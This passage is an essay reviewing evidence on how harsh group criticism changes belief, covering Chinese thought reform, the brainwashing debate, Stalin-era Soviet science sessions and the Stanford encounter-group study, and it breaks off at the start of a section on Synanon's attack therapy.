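Schein, following the psychologist Kurt Lewin, describes how one person's beliefs change in three stages. In unfreezing, the person loses what kept their old beliefs steady. Isolation cuts them off from friends who would have confirmed those beliefs, cellmates unanimously reject the beliefs, and guilt makes the person doubt their own judgment. In changing, the person finds new meanings for familiar things, often by taking the viewpoint of a cellmate who is further along. This is how Vincent learned to regard information about the price of shoes as intelligence. In refreezing, the new beliefs become stable if they fit the rest of the person's character and people nearby keep confirming them.

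The model explains why the setting after a session may matter as much as the session. A prisoner who went home lost the people who confirmed his new beliefs, whereas a researcher who accepts her colleagues' criticism keeps working beside them. But none of the stages depends on whether the new belief is true. The model is also hard to refute after the fact, since anyone can explain a faded belief by saying it never refroze.

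### What people believed after release

Of the 25 Westerners Lifton interviewed, 15 came out of prison openly confused about what they believed, eight condemned their captors and appeared to have resisted, and two appeared to be converts. Three or four years later, he counted only one lasting convert, a Jesuit. Most of the others were harsher towards Communism than before their imprisonment.

Some of the people Lifton interviewed fell between merely complying and privately accepting what they heard. Vincent described his as "a special kind of belief", which he had accepted to avoid trouble without being quite convinced. Soon after his release, he had dinner with a merchant in Hong Kong, mistook him for a Communist judge, and admitted his crimes. The next morning he wrote to his wife and denied them all. A Canadian teacher, whom Lifton calls Jane Darrow, came out defending her imprisonment.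 Three months later, her view of it still depended on which of two friends she had been talking to, one a liberal and the other a former prisoner who had kept his new beliefs. Her case looks like what Kelman calls identification, in which a person holds a belief through personal ties.

Lifton (1968) recalled that Chinese intellectuals of various ages had gone through a series of beliefs and commitments and could readily drop each one for another. If so, even sincere acceptance can be short-lived.

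Among the soldiers, compliance was much more common than conversion. *On 'modified human agents'* recounts that 36 American airmen publicly confessed to germ warfare, and that 21 Americans and one Briton refused to go home. These cases alarmed the American public. But when Schein interviewed returning prisoners, he found that most collaboration involved no change of ideology. The Chinese were poor at indoctrination but controlled prisoners effectively by breaking up the ties among them, so that men who disagreed with the camp authorities could not rely on one another. Even refusing to go home is uncertain evidence of belief, since a man who had collaborated might fear a trial.

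### The dispute over "brainwashing"

The journalist Edward Hunter brought the word "brainwashing" into English in 1950 as a translation from Chinese. According to *Brainwashing the cybernetic spectator*, by the end of the 1950s people were using it for all sorts of fears about outside influence. Lifton disliked the word because it suggested an irresistible method of total control, which he had not found. In the 1970s brainwashing became a popular explanation of why young people joined new religious movements such as the Unification Church (the "Moonies").

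The psychologist Margaret Singer was the best-known defender of this explanation. She and the sociologist Richard Ofshe argued in *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self* that the important factors are a shared view of the world, members who monitor one another and report to the organisation, and rewards and punishments for behaviour. Together these can make a person highly willing to do what the organisation wants, without physical confinement. Her evidence came largely from former members, many of whom she met as a clinician. Their families had taken some of them out, and such people may well remember a group more negatively than those who left by choice.

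Singer's critics had better figures on recruitment. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied about 1,000 people who attended residential Unification Church workshops in London in 1979. Around 90 per cent did not join, and most who did had left within two years. The sociologist James Richardson argued that many recruits were actively looking for a new way of life, and that most such groups stayed small because members kept leaving. The psychologist Dick Anthony argued that because chains and sleeplessness had produced so few lasting converts, the prison research did not support the idea that a weekend workshop could overpower someone's will. *Psychedelics as Tools for Belief Transmission* is similarly sceptical of Singer's theory, which it traces to behaviourism. In 1987 the American Psychological Association declined to accept a report from a task force that Singer chaired because it lacked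 scientific rigour, but said that it did not have enough information to take a position itself.

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki agreed that these groups had little power over newcomers, but he argued that a minority of committed members come to depend on the group so much that leaving feels almost unbearable. He called this "brainwashing." Barker's figures don't refute his claim, because a group can lose nearly all its recruits and still have a powerful hold on the few who stay. But the claim is hard to test, since to an outsider, a member who cannot bear to leave looks much like one who is simply devoted.

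The critics have the stronger case on recruitment, but there is little evidence on either side about what happens to long-standing members. That second question matters more for a research group, because its members usually already share its aims when they join.

### From captives to people who can resign

Anthony's argument is a sound objection to the idea of irresistible techniques, but it doesn't show that criticism affects free people even less than prisoners. Most of Lifton's Westerners had no sympathy with Communism before their arrest, and they later went home to people who rejected it. A researcher typically joins a group because she trusts its judgment, and she stays among people who share that judgment. A prisoner can also tell himself that he confessed because of the chains, whereas someone who chose to attend a session can't explain her agreement that way and may find it easier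 to decide that her critics were right.

The right to resign protects people, but how much depends on what they would lose by leaving. If a researcher can find another job within a month, she can treat harsh criticism as advice. If her home, friends and visa all come through the group, her position is more like that of Hu, who applied to his college freely and then could not risk failing.

The interviews also show how much memories can change. A Belgian bishop who had resisted better than most told Lifton, some years after his release, a story in which he always outwitted his captors. Lifton knew from their talks in Hong Kong that this was inaccurate. The lasting convert had distorted his memories in the opposite direction, to excuse the people who imprisoned him. Former members of a research group have the same reasons to revise their accounts of the past, and usually nobody took notes at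 the time.

The Westerners Lifton interviewed consistently said that thought reform had done them some good. They felt more sensitive to other people and more confident, which Lifton compared to the well-being people report after surviving many kinds of severe stress. The same experience had made several of them confess to crimes they never committed, so feeling helped by criticism is no sign that the criticism was accurate.

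## Archive studies of criticism sessions in Soviet science

Soviet scientists under Stalin faced organised criticism while still going to work and sleeping at home, and many knew their subject better than their critics did. In those respects they were closer to a modern research group than the prisoners in Chinese study groups were. But they had good reason to be afraid. The state shot 12 of the 52 full members of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences between 1936 and 1938, according to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019). The plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, a former president of the academy, starved to death in prison in 1943.

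### The rules of criticism and discussion

In *Rituals of Stalinist Culture at Work*, Kojevnikov (1998) uses party files and published minutes to reconstruct two practices that scientists adopted from Communist Party meetings after the Second World War. A "discussion" dealt with a theoretical question that the authorities had not yet settled. "Criticism and self-criticism" usually dealt with a person's conduct, often that of a local boss. A single meeting could include both.

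Party members could normally attack their boss only when a more senior official called a meeting for that purpose and presided over it. The rules then forbade the boss to silence his critics or defend himself. Junior staff in any organisation might welcome such protection, but here they had it only while a higher official wanted the boss criticised.

The model for these sessions was a meeting on philosophy in June 1947. Andrei Zhdanov, the Politburo member responsible for ideology, invited philosophers to criticise a textbook by Georgii Aleksandrov, their superior as head of the party's propaganda department. The Central Committee had found an earlier meeting too mild. This time almost 50 people spoke over more than a week, and 20 more added written remarks. They gathered that Stalin disliked the book but didn't know why, so they had to guess at his objections. Some used the occasion to attack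 old rivals or to impress Zhdanov, who summed up at the end.

Aleksandrov then had to confess without sounding defensive, but accepting the gravest charges would have ruined him. He thanked his critics, listed his mistakes, and then urged everyone to learn from his case. Three months later he lost his party post and became director of the Institute of Philosophy, in charge of some of his critics. The historian Lorenz Erren, quoted in The Insider, noticed a similar limit to confessions in public trials of the 1930s, where defendants admitted many professional and personal blunders but never disloyalty to the party or to Stalin. Erren also describes people as playing "Soviet roulette", because they could not tell in a given case how to reconcile the call for criticism with official ideology.

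A discussion closed when a vote or a higher authority settled the question. The losers then had to "disarm", which meant giving up both their position and any organised support for it. Later meetings could praise the decision, apply it, or hear more self-criticism. Anyone who kept arguing was then regarded as a saboteur rather than an opponent in a debate.

### The August 1948 session

Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist and president of the agricultural academy, denied that genes exist. He taught that plants pass on changes they acquire during life, and called this "Michurinist" biology after a well-known fruit breeder. In April 1948 Zhdanov's son Iurii, who headed the party's science section, said in a lecture that both sides had merit and that Lysenko had done damage by suppressing other approaches. Lysenko complained to Stalin, who took his side. Medvedev (2003) recounts in *Stalin och Lysenko*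 that on 27 July Lysenko and the party secretary Georgii Malenkov went to the Kremlin to get Stalin's approval for Lysenko's report on biology.

The academy met from 31 July to 7 August, with about 700 people present. Lysenko's report filled the first day. He called the belief in a separate hereditary substance reactionary and idealist, and the inheritance of acquired characteristics materialist. The next day he took the participants to see his branching wheat. He had promised Stalin that it would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, while ordinary wheat then yielded 700 to 800.

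Borinskaya and colleagues count only eight defenders of genetics among the 56 speakers. This count is poor evidence of what Soviet biologists thought. The Politburo had just approved new academy members from Lysenko's camp, and the organisers worked so fast that most of his opponents elsewhere never heard about the session. The geneticist Iosif Rapoport learned of it by chance at the last moment and had trouble getting into the building.

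The eight based part of their argument on practical results. Rapoport described chemicals that produce mutations and could speed up plant breeding, and the physiologist Boris Zavadovskii pointed to millions of hectares sown with varieties that geneticists had developed. The botanist Petr Zhukovskii asked for another free discussion somewhere else. One of Lysenko's supporters replied that the discussion had ended years before, at a meeting in a journal's offices, and that the geneticists had been guilty of factionalism ever since.

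On the last day, *Pravda*, the party newspaper, printed *Zhdanov Letter to the Central Committee* (Zhdanov, 1948), a letter to Stalin in which Iurii Zhdanov confessed his mistakes. He wrote that he should not have given the lecture or criticised Lysenko so sharply in public, and he blamed a "university habit" of saying what he thought in scientific controversies. He also said he had been wrong to look for common ground, since in science, as in politics, principles "do not reconcile themselves but conquer". Yet he repeated several of his objections, including that Lysenko had bred no important plant varieties and ran the academy badly. A confession could therefore keep some true criticisms, as long as its author gave way on the main question.

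In *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948), Lysenko began his closing speech by announcing that the Central Committee had "examined my report and approved it", and the audience rose to applaud. He then described grafting a tomato variety with cut leaves and yellow fruit onto one with potato-like leaves and red fruit. Some seeds from the lower plant grew into plants with cut leaves and yellow fruit, which he took as proof that grafting changes heredity. Zhukovskii had suspected accidental cross-pollination, but Lysenko answered that a cross would have given red fruit.

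This was an argument about evidence, and a geneticist could have answered it. For example, someone might have mixed up the seeds, and seed from the upper plant would have produced tomatoes like these. But Lysenko had already announced the party's decision, so anyone who raised the possibility would have been contradicting the Central Committee.

Three of the eight recanted at once. In *Recantation*, Zhukovskii (1948) promised to fight for Michurinist biology and to protect Lysenko's prestige. He insisted that he had decided the night before, without knowing about the letter in *Pravda*, and that he was not acting out of cowardice. The reasons he gave were a sleepless night, a reproach from the chairman, the unity of the meeting and the weakness of the opposition, none of which has any bearing on how plants inherit their characteristics. He still disagreed with Lysenko on one point, maintaining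 that members of the same species compete with one another.

Four more of the eight recanted later. Only Rapoport refused, and the party expelled him. He could not return to science for about ten years.

### Laboratories, teaching and jobs

The leadership of the USSR Academy of Sciences, the main Soviet scientific body, held its own self-criticism meeting from 24 to 26 August. In the resolution, *Party Control of Science* (1948), the leaders admitted that they had directed the biological institutes unsatisfactorily and had supported "pseudo-science". In an accompanying decree, *Michurinist Biology* (1948), they closed three laboratories, including the geneticist Nikolai Dubinin's, and removed the evolutionary biologist Ivan Schmalhausen from his institute. They also ordered new research plans, a new training programme for researchers, and the removal of geneticists from the scientific councils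 and journal editorial boards that would judge future work.

Universities suffered more. The minister of higher education ordered the dismissal of everyone who had actively fought the Michurinists. A later commission head, whom Borinskaya and colleagues cite, counted 127 teachers dismissed in autumn 1948 alone, 66 of them professors. He put the total dismissed, demoted or removed from leadership at several thousand. Officials withdrew textbooks, and mutant strains needed for further experiments were destroyed. Control was not quite complete, because the party's Secretariat rejected a proposal to remove some biology books from public libraries.

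### Linguistics, physiology and physics

In linguistics, the same kinds of meetings helped first one side and then the other. The late Nikolai Marr had taught that languages pass through stages matching the stages of society and will eventually merge. After August 1948, his followers copied Lysenko's session, down to the titles of its speeches. Over the next year, they used criticism meetings to subdue their opponents one institute at a time. Viktor Vinogradov, the most senior of those opponents, criticised himself in public more than once and resigned as a dean. By early 1950, the field was close to a consensus that Marr had been right.

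Then the leaders of Soviet Georgia introduced Stalin to Arnold Chikobava, a Georgian linguist who had never given in. According to a history quoted on the blog Abandoned Footnotes, the Georgian party leader, Kandid Charkviani, argued that Marr had offered no credible evidence for one of his ideas. Charkviani also quoted Stalin in support of national languages and complained that Marr's support for Latin alphabets insulted the ancient languages of the Caucasus. He thus combined a sound objection with flattery and national grievance, and nobody knows which persuaded Stalin.

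In May 1950 *Pravda* opened a "free discussion" with an article by Chikobava. For six weeks it printed articles for and against Marr in roughly equal numbers, though Marr's followers probably sent in more. In the seventh week Stalin wrote against Marr, declaring that "no science can develop and flourish without a battle of opinions". His article ended the discussion, and Marr's leading followers lost their administrative posts. Vinogradov took charge of the field, and linguists went back to the comparative methods used abroad.

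Physiologists had less to disagree about, and at their session in the summer of 1950, pupils of the late Ivan Pavlov competed to show who followed him most faithfully and so deserved to run his institutes. Iurii Zhdanov had spent about a year preparing the meeting, mainly to break Leon Orbeli's hold on those institutes, and this time he got Stalin's approval in advance. Orbeli's objection to the accusatory style of the criticism angered the audience more than his alleged scientific errors had. He had to make a second, humbler speech, and the session replaced his monopoly with another one.

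A group of physicists from Moscow University planned to use a conference in March 1949 to push better-placed colleagues in the Academy of Sciences towards self-criticism, but the Secretariat postponed it indefinitely and it never took place. Borinskaya and colleagues give the usual explanation, that the state needed nuclear physics for its weapons. Drawing on the archives, Kojevnikov thinks the propaganda official Dmitrii Shepilov, perhaps with the president of the Academy, persuaded the Secretariat that the organisers were not ready. On either account, quantum theory was not saved by scientific argument.

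### Ritual or political authority

Soviet Communists counted biology, philosophy, linguistics, physiology and political economy as their five great ideological successes in scholarship. Kojevnikov argues that these had the same form but no scientific content in common. Officials told scholars to criticise one another, scholars used this to pursue quarrels they already had, and the results varied because the rules did not determine who would win. Dozens of smaller meetings ended without a decisive result or changed very little.

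The historian Nikolai Krementsov, in *Stalinist Science* (1997), gives political authority a larger role. He sees the campaign as an effort by party agencies to control scientists and make the Central Committee the highest authority on scientific questions, and he links the defeat of genetics to the start of the Cold War. Kojevnikov objects that this generalises from biology alone. Linguistics supports his objection, because the party Secretariat turned down a chance to settle a dispute in that field. In January 1950, party officials were willing to host a meeting that would have completed the victory of Marr's followers, but the Secretariat told the Academy of Sciences to organise the discussion itself.

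Ethan Pollock's *Stalin and the Soviet Science Wars* (2006) examines six post-war disputes and gives Stalin a more central role. Stalin edited reports on genetics and physiology, wrote on linguistics and economics, and wanted to show that scientific truth and party doctrine supported each other. If Pollock is right, scholars were often guessing at Stalin's opinion, and in some cases he may not yet have formed one.

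Biology is the hardest case for Kojevnikov's claim that results were open. In October 1947, nine months before the session, Stalin wrote to Lysenko that Michurin's approach was the only scientific one, and Borinskaya and colleagues conclude that Lysenko was bound to win. The scientists did not know this, and apparently neither did Iurii Zhdanov when he gave his lecture, so the outcome still seemed open to the participants.

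Linguistics is the best case for separating the effects of the ritual from those of political authority, because the field, the people and the ritual stayed almost the same while Stalin's position became known. A single article by Stalin reversed the consensus that two years of meetings had produced. The ritual explains why colleagues attacked one another, why confessions sounded alike and why each major dispute had to end in one answer, and political authority explains which answer that was. The process that led linguists to the better theory could just as easily have led them to the worse one.

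Staff may wait to learn a research director's opinion before they give their own, even though a director has far less power than Stalin had. Their agreement then adds little information beyond the director's own opinion.

### Compliance and conversion

Historians can establish from the archives what scientists said in public, who lost a job, and what universities taught, but private belief is harder to recover. Kojevnikov, replying to a critic in *Toward a Post-Cold War Historiography*, distinguishes the roles people had to play from the people themselves, and notes that one early Western observer mistook Aleksandrov, a party hack, for a man of principle. Historians even disagree about who confessed. Borinskaya and colleagues write that Orbeli refused to repent in August 1948, while Kojevnikov writes that he repented but failed to convince the audience that he meant it.

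Private papers sometimes help show whether people believed what they said in public. Sergei Vavilov, president of the Academy of Sciences and brother of the geneticist who died in prison, publicly endorsed Lysenko's ideas but wrote in his diary, "Everything is so sad and shameful".

The evidence about Zhukovskii comes from the memory of his student Zhores Medvedev, who was working at a botanical garden in Crimea when Zhukovskii visited soon after recanting. In *A dangerous occupation*, Medvedev (2010) recalls that Zhukovskii had tears in his eyes and said he had made "a shameful treaty" with Lysenko for the sake of his students. Zhukovskii was comparing himself to Lenin, who in 1918 accepted harsh peace terms from Germany that lasted only months. Medvedev published this 62 years later, out of evident affection for his teacher, and he dates the newspaper publication of Lysenko's report three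 days too early. But the story fits the recantation, in which Zhukovskii gave no biological reasons, and Zhukovskii did keep his post.

People's later actions are stronger evidence because they don't depend on anyone's recollection. Sos Alikhanian defended genetics at the session and then recanted. According to *Emergence of Molecular Biology*, he worked on the genetics of microorganisms in the 1950s, first at an antibiotics institute and from 1958 at an atomic energy institute. The wheat breeder Pavel Luk'ianenko told the session that he followed Michurinist methods, but he had used genetic methods to breed his rust-resistant wheat. In 1955, when repression had eased, more than 300 scientists signed a letter asking the party leadership to end Lysenko's domination of biology. Many of them were physicists who had never had to recant, and the 1953 discovery of DNA's structure had since strengthened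 the case against Lysenko.

These cases suggest that experts often complied with the criticism but were rarely persuaded by it. The difference may be smaller than it appears, since a geneticist who came to believe Lysenko had no reason to return to genetics, and one who left research produced no later work to compare with the confession.

Not every scientist who sounded like Lysenko was a convert. Some leading Soviet microbiologists of the 1950s believed that bacteria inherit acquired characteristics, but so did some microbiologists in the West, where the idea had survived longer in bacteriology than in the rest of biology. Lysenko criticised these Soviet microbiologists for holding the idea in the wrong form.

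Lysenko's ideas may have lasted longest among people who learned them as students and so had nothing to recant. His followers kept many teaching posts in agricultural colleges after he lost the government's support in 1964. One of his students, the vegetable grower Pyotr Kononkov, published a book in 2014 that portrays Lysenko as a great scientist who saved the country from famine.

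## Outcome studies of encounter groups

Encounter groups were much easier to study than Lifton's prisoners or the Soviet biologists. The participants were volunteers who could leave, and the groups met for a limited number of hours. Researchers could test participants before the first meeting, at the end and months later, and compare them with similar people who had joined no group. Nobody tested the prisoners or the biologists before they were criticized, so historians have to infer what they believed beforehand.

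### From training groups to encounter groups

Encounter groups grew out of a workshop that Kurt Lewin ran for Connecticut in 1946 to train leaders who could ease racial tensions. According to Yalom's *Theory & Practice* (1995), Lewin placed observers in discussion groups of ten and had them compare notes with the group leaders every evening. Some participants asked to listen, and the staff reluctantly agreed. People found it so gripping to hear their own behaviour discussed that soon everyone came and joined in, sometimes for three hours. The organisers developed this into the T-group (T for "training"), and in the mid-1960s the psychologist Carl Rogers coined the name "encounter group" for its more personal and emotional successors. In these, eight to twenty people sat together for hours or days and talked mostly about what was happening among them. They were supposed to drop their social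 manners, admit self-doubt and tell one another frankly how they came across. Some leaders kept the group's attention on one member for a long time, in the "hot seat". Others set exercises, such as imagining a fight between one's weak self and one's strong self.

Early T-group trainers thought feedback worked best when it concerned something that had just happened in the group and the recipient asked the other members whether they agreed. Asking the others can reveal that a critic has misread a remark, unless the whole group has misread it the same way. Yalom writes that leaders gradually gave up this attitude of joint research as T-groups turned into encounter groups.

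The American Psychiatric Association set up a task force on encounter groups in 1969. Its report, *Encounter Groups and Psychiatry* (1970), found almost no controlled research. Published rates of harm were mostly very low, but they depended on what was counted as harm. The National Training Laboratory, which ran T-groups, reported that 33 of 14,200 participants (0.2 per cent) had to leave because of disruptive reactions, but in one of its programmes 10 to 15 per cent of participants consulted the resident psychiatrist. The psychologist J. R. Gibb thought critics had greatly exaggerated the dangers, and cited a study with only four bad outcomes among 1,200 YMCA directors, though the investigators had interviewed just 16 of them.

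### The Stanford study

Morton Lieberman, Irvin Yalom and Matthew Miles published a far more careful study in 1973 as *Encounter Groups: First Facts*. They offered encounter groups at Stanford University as a course for credit, and 210 undergraduates aged 18 to 22 signed up. The researchers assigned them at random to 18 groups, balanced for sex, race and previous encounter experience. Each group met for 30 hours, which its leader could hold as one marathon session or spread over several weeks. Sixteen groups had experienced leaders from rival schools, including Gestalt therapy, psychodrama, psychoanalysis and Synanon. The other two had no leader and followed recorded instructions. Another 69 similar students joined no group but took the same tests.

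Published counts of the students differ slightly. Yalom gives 210 at the start but 206 in his results, *Groups For Personal Change* (Lieberman, 1975) gives 208, and *What Is the Effect of Being in an Encounter Group?* (Smith) gives 209. These differences barely change the percentages. Including or excluding the 40 students who dropped out before attending half the meetings has a larger effect, since only 170 finished.

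The students took tests before the first meeting, just after the last one and six months later. The tests covered self-esteem, values, psychological defences, attitudes to other people, friendships and major life decisions. Leaders, fellow members and friends outside the group also assessed how each student had changed. The researchers combined the test results and these assessments into one verdict on each student.

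By that assessment, 34 per cent of the students who began had gained by the end, and three-quarters of those who gained kept their gains at follow-up. Roughly another third showed no lasting change. Sixteen students, or 8 per cent of those who began, were casualties, meaning that the group had injured them psychologically and they had not recovered months later. About as many again changed for the worse without such an injury, bringing the total for negative change to around 16 per cent. The rest dropped out. Yalom points out that nobody expects students who drop a course to profit from it. Excluding them raises the share who gained to 39 per cent and the casualty rate to about 9 per cent.

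The students who joined no group changed much less in either direction, so the groups did affect people, though not especially strongly. Lieberman compares the groups' average success rate of 33 per cent with 67 per cent in studies of individual psychotherapy. He calls the comparison risky, and it probably makes therapy look better, because patients start with complaints that can improve and most of these students had no such complaints.

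### Leaders and their methods

A leader's school was a poor predictor of what would happen in the group. One of the two leaders trained in transactional analysis ran a highly successful group and the other a highly unsuccessful one, and the two Gestalt groups differed just as much. The researchers therefore had observers record what the leaders actually did, and found four clusters of behaviours that tended to occur together.

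Emotional stimulation meant challenging and confronting members, and setting an example by taking personal risks. Caring meant warmth, support and protection. Meaning attribution meant explaining what was happening and offering members ideas for making sense of it. Executive function meant setting rules, managing time, stopping people and suggesting next steps. Members did better the more caring and explanation they received, and they needed both. Stimulation and executive control worked best in moderate amounts. Too little stimulation left a group lifeless, and too much, especially with little explanation, pressed members for more emotion than they could absorb.

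Smith's summary of the early results compares two types of leader. "Energisers", who included both Synanon leaders, were dominating and demanding, though many were also warm. "Providers" were caring and paid attention to individuals, but didn't push them as hard.

| | Energisers (5 groups) | Providers (3 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | 17% | 3% |
| Dropouts | 17% | 8% |
| Members' self-esteem | Fell | Rose |
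| Members' view of other people | Simpler and less favourable | More complex and more favourable |
| Enthusiasm at the end | Highest of all types | Favourable |
| Six months later | A third had changed their minds | Far fewer had changed their minds |

Each group had about a dozen students, so the casualty figures come to nine or ten people in the energisers' groups and one in the providers'. One energiser, who had three students hurt in his group, described the members as "too infantile to take responsibility for themselves" and said he had simply gone ahead and had a good time.

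Students were randomly assigned to groups, so differences among them are unlikely to explain such a gap. Leaders' behavior was not randomized, however, and a leader may become aggressive because a group is already going badly. With only three groups on one side, a single unusual group could also change the comparison a good deal.

The groups with many casualties did not also produce the most students with large gains, so the results don't support many encounter leaders' belief that great gains required great risks. None of the students who were worse off at the end had moved into the improved category six months later.

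Lieberman reports that students who ended up worse off had expressed more hostility than those who gained. Venting anger may have harmed them, or they may have been angry because things were going badly. Self-disclosure helped people when it was safe and they could make intellectual sense of what they had revealed. All the groups were at least moderately expressive, so the study can't show how a reserved group would have done.

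### How participants were injured

The researchers looked for casualties among students who dropped out, asked for urgent psychiatric help, entered therapy, lost self-esteem or spoke badly of their group. They also asked every member to name anyone who had been hurt, and this method worked best. A student named by more than one member was very probably a casualty. The leaders recognised only two of the 16 casualties. The person who runs a feedback session may therefore be a poor judge of whether it hurt anybody, and asking everyone else who was there takes little effort.

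Yalom and Lieberman described in 1971 how the injuries came about. Some students were attacked by the leader, or by other members while the leader failed to protect them. Others felt rejected. Some felt they had failed because they could not produce the emotion the group demanded, while others were too stirred up to cope. Still others had hoped the group would solve problems that needed long psychotherapy.

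A group can harm a member without hostility by demanding emotion the member doesn't feel. A friendly group may insist that everyone show strong feelings or, in a research community, that everyone find a serious fault in themselves. A member who finds nothing to offer can feel defective and may invent a feeling or a fault.

Low self-esteem did not by itself predict injury, since many of the students who gained most had it too. The casualties also had a very negative view of other people and uncritically high hopes of encounter groups, whereas the high gainers had started out more cautious. Some fragile students came through unharmed in groups where the leader let them take part as much or as little as they wanted. The most successful leader kept asking members how far they wanted to go, and stopped when they asked.

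### The dispute over the casualty rate

Smith wrote before the book appeared and worked from three earlier papers. He objected that the researchers had counted harm in two ways. For students who joined no group, the casualty rate was the share who entered psychotherapy during the six months, which was 3 per cent. For group members, the researchers relied on interviews. They counted some students who had never seen a therapist, and excluded some who had because those students had wanted both therapy and a group from the start. Only seven of the 209 group members were casualties who entered therapy, which is also about 3 per cent. Smith concluded that nobody had shown the groups to be damaging.

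Smith was right about the comparison, and no one can tell how many of the 16 would have become just as distressed during an ordinary term. But entering therapy is a poor measure of injury, because someone hurt in a group may well avoid therapists afterwards. Smith also notes that the researchers failed to contact some suspected casualties.

Of 17 groups, six had no casualties, seven had one and four had more than one. This spread is close to what chance would produce, although Lieberman, Yalom and Miles thought it could not be random. If 16 casualties fell by chance among 17 equal groups, about six groups would have none, six would have one and four would have more than one. Better evidence that leadership mattered is that energisers led three of the four groups with more than one casualty, though they led only five groups altogether. If leadership made no difference, a result at least that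 lopsided would occur about one time in 20. This evidence is suggestive, and roughly as strong as a study of 18 groups could be expected to provide.

The risk outside the study could be higher. Lieberman surveyed 500 people who used growth centres, where encounter groups were usually held, and eight in ten had been in therapy or still were. Their stress levels resembled those of psychiatric patients. The Stanford students could also leave easily. Smith found that the types of leader with severe casualties also had many dropouts, but that the dropouts were not especially likely to be casualties. He inferred that people had protected themselves by leaving. A student who quit lost only a few course credits, but a researcher who walks out on her colleagues may lose much more.

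### Satisfaction and measured change

Students' opinions of the groups were much more favorable than their test results. Of the 170 who finished, 78 per cent called the experience constructive, 65 per cent pleasant and 61 per cent a good learning experience. More than 90 per cent thought encounter groups should be a regular part of the elective curriculum. At the end, students who saw the experience as productive outnumbered those who saw it negatively by 4.7 to one. Six months later the ratio had dropped to 2.3 to one, while the share with measurable gains had stayed at about a third. Even some of the casualties recommended encounter groups to other people.

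Structured exercises may explain part of the difference. Lieberman found that when leaders used many of them, members felt closer to one another, thought the leader more competent and were more enthusiastic about how much they had learned, but they did not gain more. One leader used an average of eight exercises a meeting. Members of that group were among the most enthusiastic at the end, but none of them showed a positive change. This was a single group, but it suggests how a harmful or useless method could spread, because pleased participants recommend it and the leader sees only that they are pleased.

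The tests were imperfect too. Many were questionnaires that the students filled in about themselves, and a student might know of a real change that no questionnaire covered. Still, the verdict was based on other people's opinions and several kinds of test, and it didn't depend on whether the student had enjoyed the course.

Yalom's *The Impact of a Weekend Group Experience on Individual Therapy* reports a smaller experiment, in which 33 patients in long-term individual therapy each attended one of three weekend groups. Two groups used Gestalt methods to arouse strong feelings, and the third practised meditation and tai chi. Six weeks later, patients from the Gestalt groups had made more progress in their individual therapy on some measures than those from the meditation group, but by 12 weeks the difference had disappeared.

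### Large-group trainings and later research on harm

From the early 1970s, commercial programmes such as est (later succeeded by the Forum) and Lifespring took encounter methods to much larger audiences. Two or three hundred people at a time listened to inspirational lectures and split into pairs or small groups for exercises. Yalom estimates that more than a million people had attended est or the Forum by the mid-1990s. Lifespring also sold a 50-hour advanced course in groups of 20 to 35, which he thought differed little from 1960s encounter groups.

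Attendance on that scale shows that the trainings were popular, but it is weak evidence that they helped anyone, since exercises at Stanford had made people enthusiastic without changing them more. Even good results would be weak evidence about the effects of frank group criticism, because participants spend much of a large-group training listening to the person on the stage.

Harm in group therapy is still under-researched, according to *Negative effects during multicomponent group-based treatment* (2023), a study of 330 patients at several sites. Only ten of the 40 studies reviewed in *Group-Based Interventions for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* gave any information about adverse effects. The review found that serious adverse effects were rare, but the other 30 studies might have missed them.

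*No pain, no gain revisited* reports that between 5 and 10 per cent of adult patients in clinical trials of psychotherapy end up worse off than when they started. Stanford's 8 per cent falls within that range, but the comparison is rough because the two figures measure different things. A therapy patient counts as worse if their symptoms have increased for any reason, including a divorce or an illness that was already getting worse. The Stanford researchers tried to count only injuries that the group had caused, and most of their students had not come for treatment.

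Later researchers can also answer Smith's objection better by measuring unwanted effects in the same way in a comparison group. *Unwanted Effects Within a Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Group* (Muschalla, Flöge and Linden, 2020) reports a trial that randomly assigned whole groups to therapy or recreation. This comparison helps separate harm done by the therapy from the ordinary strain of spending time in a group. Nobody seems to have run such a trial on harsh feedback among colleagues.

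### Whether participants saw themselves more accurately

These studies measured wellbeing, values and self-image, but rarely tested whether people's beliefs had become more accurate. T-group trainers taught that everyone has a "blind area" of things that others know about them but they don't, and that feedback shrinks it. But a rise in self-esteem doesn't show that a blind area has shrunk. Someone with an inflated opinion of herself might need to lose some self-esteem to see herself correctly, and under the Stanford scoring, that loss would have counted against the group.

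The changes the Stanford researchers did find seem partly to reflect participants adopting the groups' own outlook. Values shifted most. Participants put more weight on growth, change and personal relationships, which encounter leaders preached, and some came to see themselves as softer and more lenient. Lieberman found no general change in how they saw the world around them or the important people in their lives, or in their relationships outside the group. A student may have had good reasons to adopt the new values, but the tests could not distinguish those from a wish to resemble others in the group.

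Members did better when leaders gave them a way to understand their experience, but Yalom notes that several quite different kinds of explanation seemed to work. A Gestalt therapist and a psychoanalyst can give the same person conflicting accounts of why he avoids arguments, and if both accounts help him, that is not evidence that either is true. Similarly, a researcher may get back to work after her colleagues tell her that perfectionism has been holding her back, even if the real problem was a badly designed project.

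Johnson came closer to measuring accuracy, by testing whether members' ratings of themselves moved towards the ratings others in the group gave them. They did on two of the scales, but not on the simpler ones. Members also learned to make finer distinctions among one another, which suggests that they were paying attention to real differences between people. But two ratings can converge because a member has noticed something true about herself, has accepted the group's mistake, or has brought the others round to her view. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing both ratings with a record of her behaviour, such as how often she interrupts people in meetings.

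## Treatment trials and institutional records of attack therapy

The Stanford researchers could not prove that aggressive leaders caused the injuries. Addiction researchers ran a stronger test by randomly assigning patients to harsh or gentle treatment. The most extreme harsh treatment is attack therapy, in which a group or therapist verbally assaults a person to break down denial. Much of it goes back to Synanon, whose methods two of the Stanford leaders used.

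### The Synanon Game

Charles Dederich had been sober for less than a year when he began holding a weekly discussion for alcoholics in Ocean Park, California, in January 1958. *The Use of Confrontation in Addiction Treatment* (White and Miller, 2007) traces the Game to these meetings, where Dederich's loud and profane manner set the tone. By September he and his followers had fallen out with local Alcoholics Anonymous groups, and they left to form Synanon, where former addicts treated one another.

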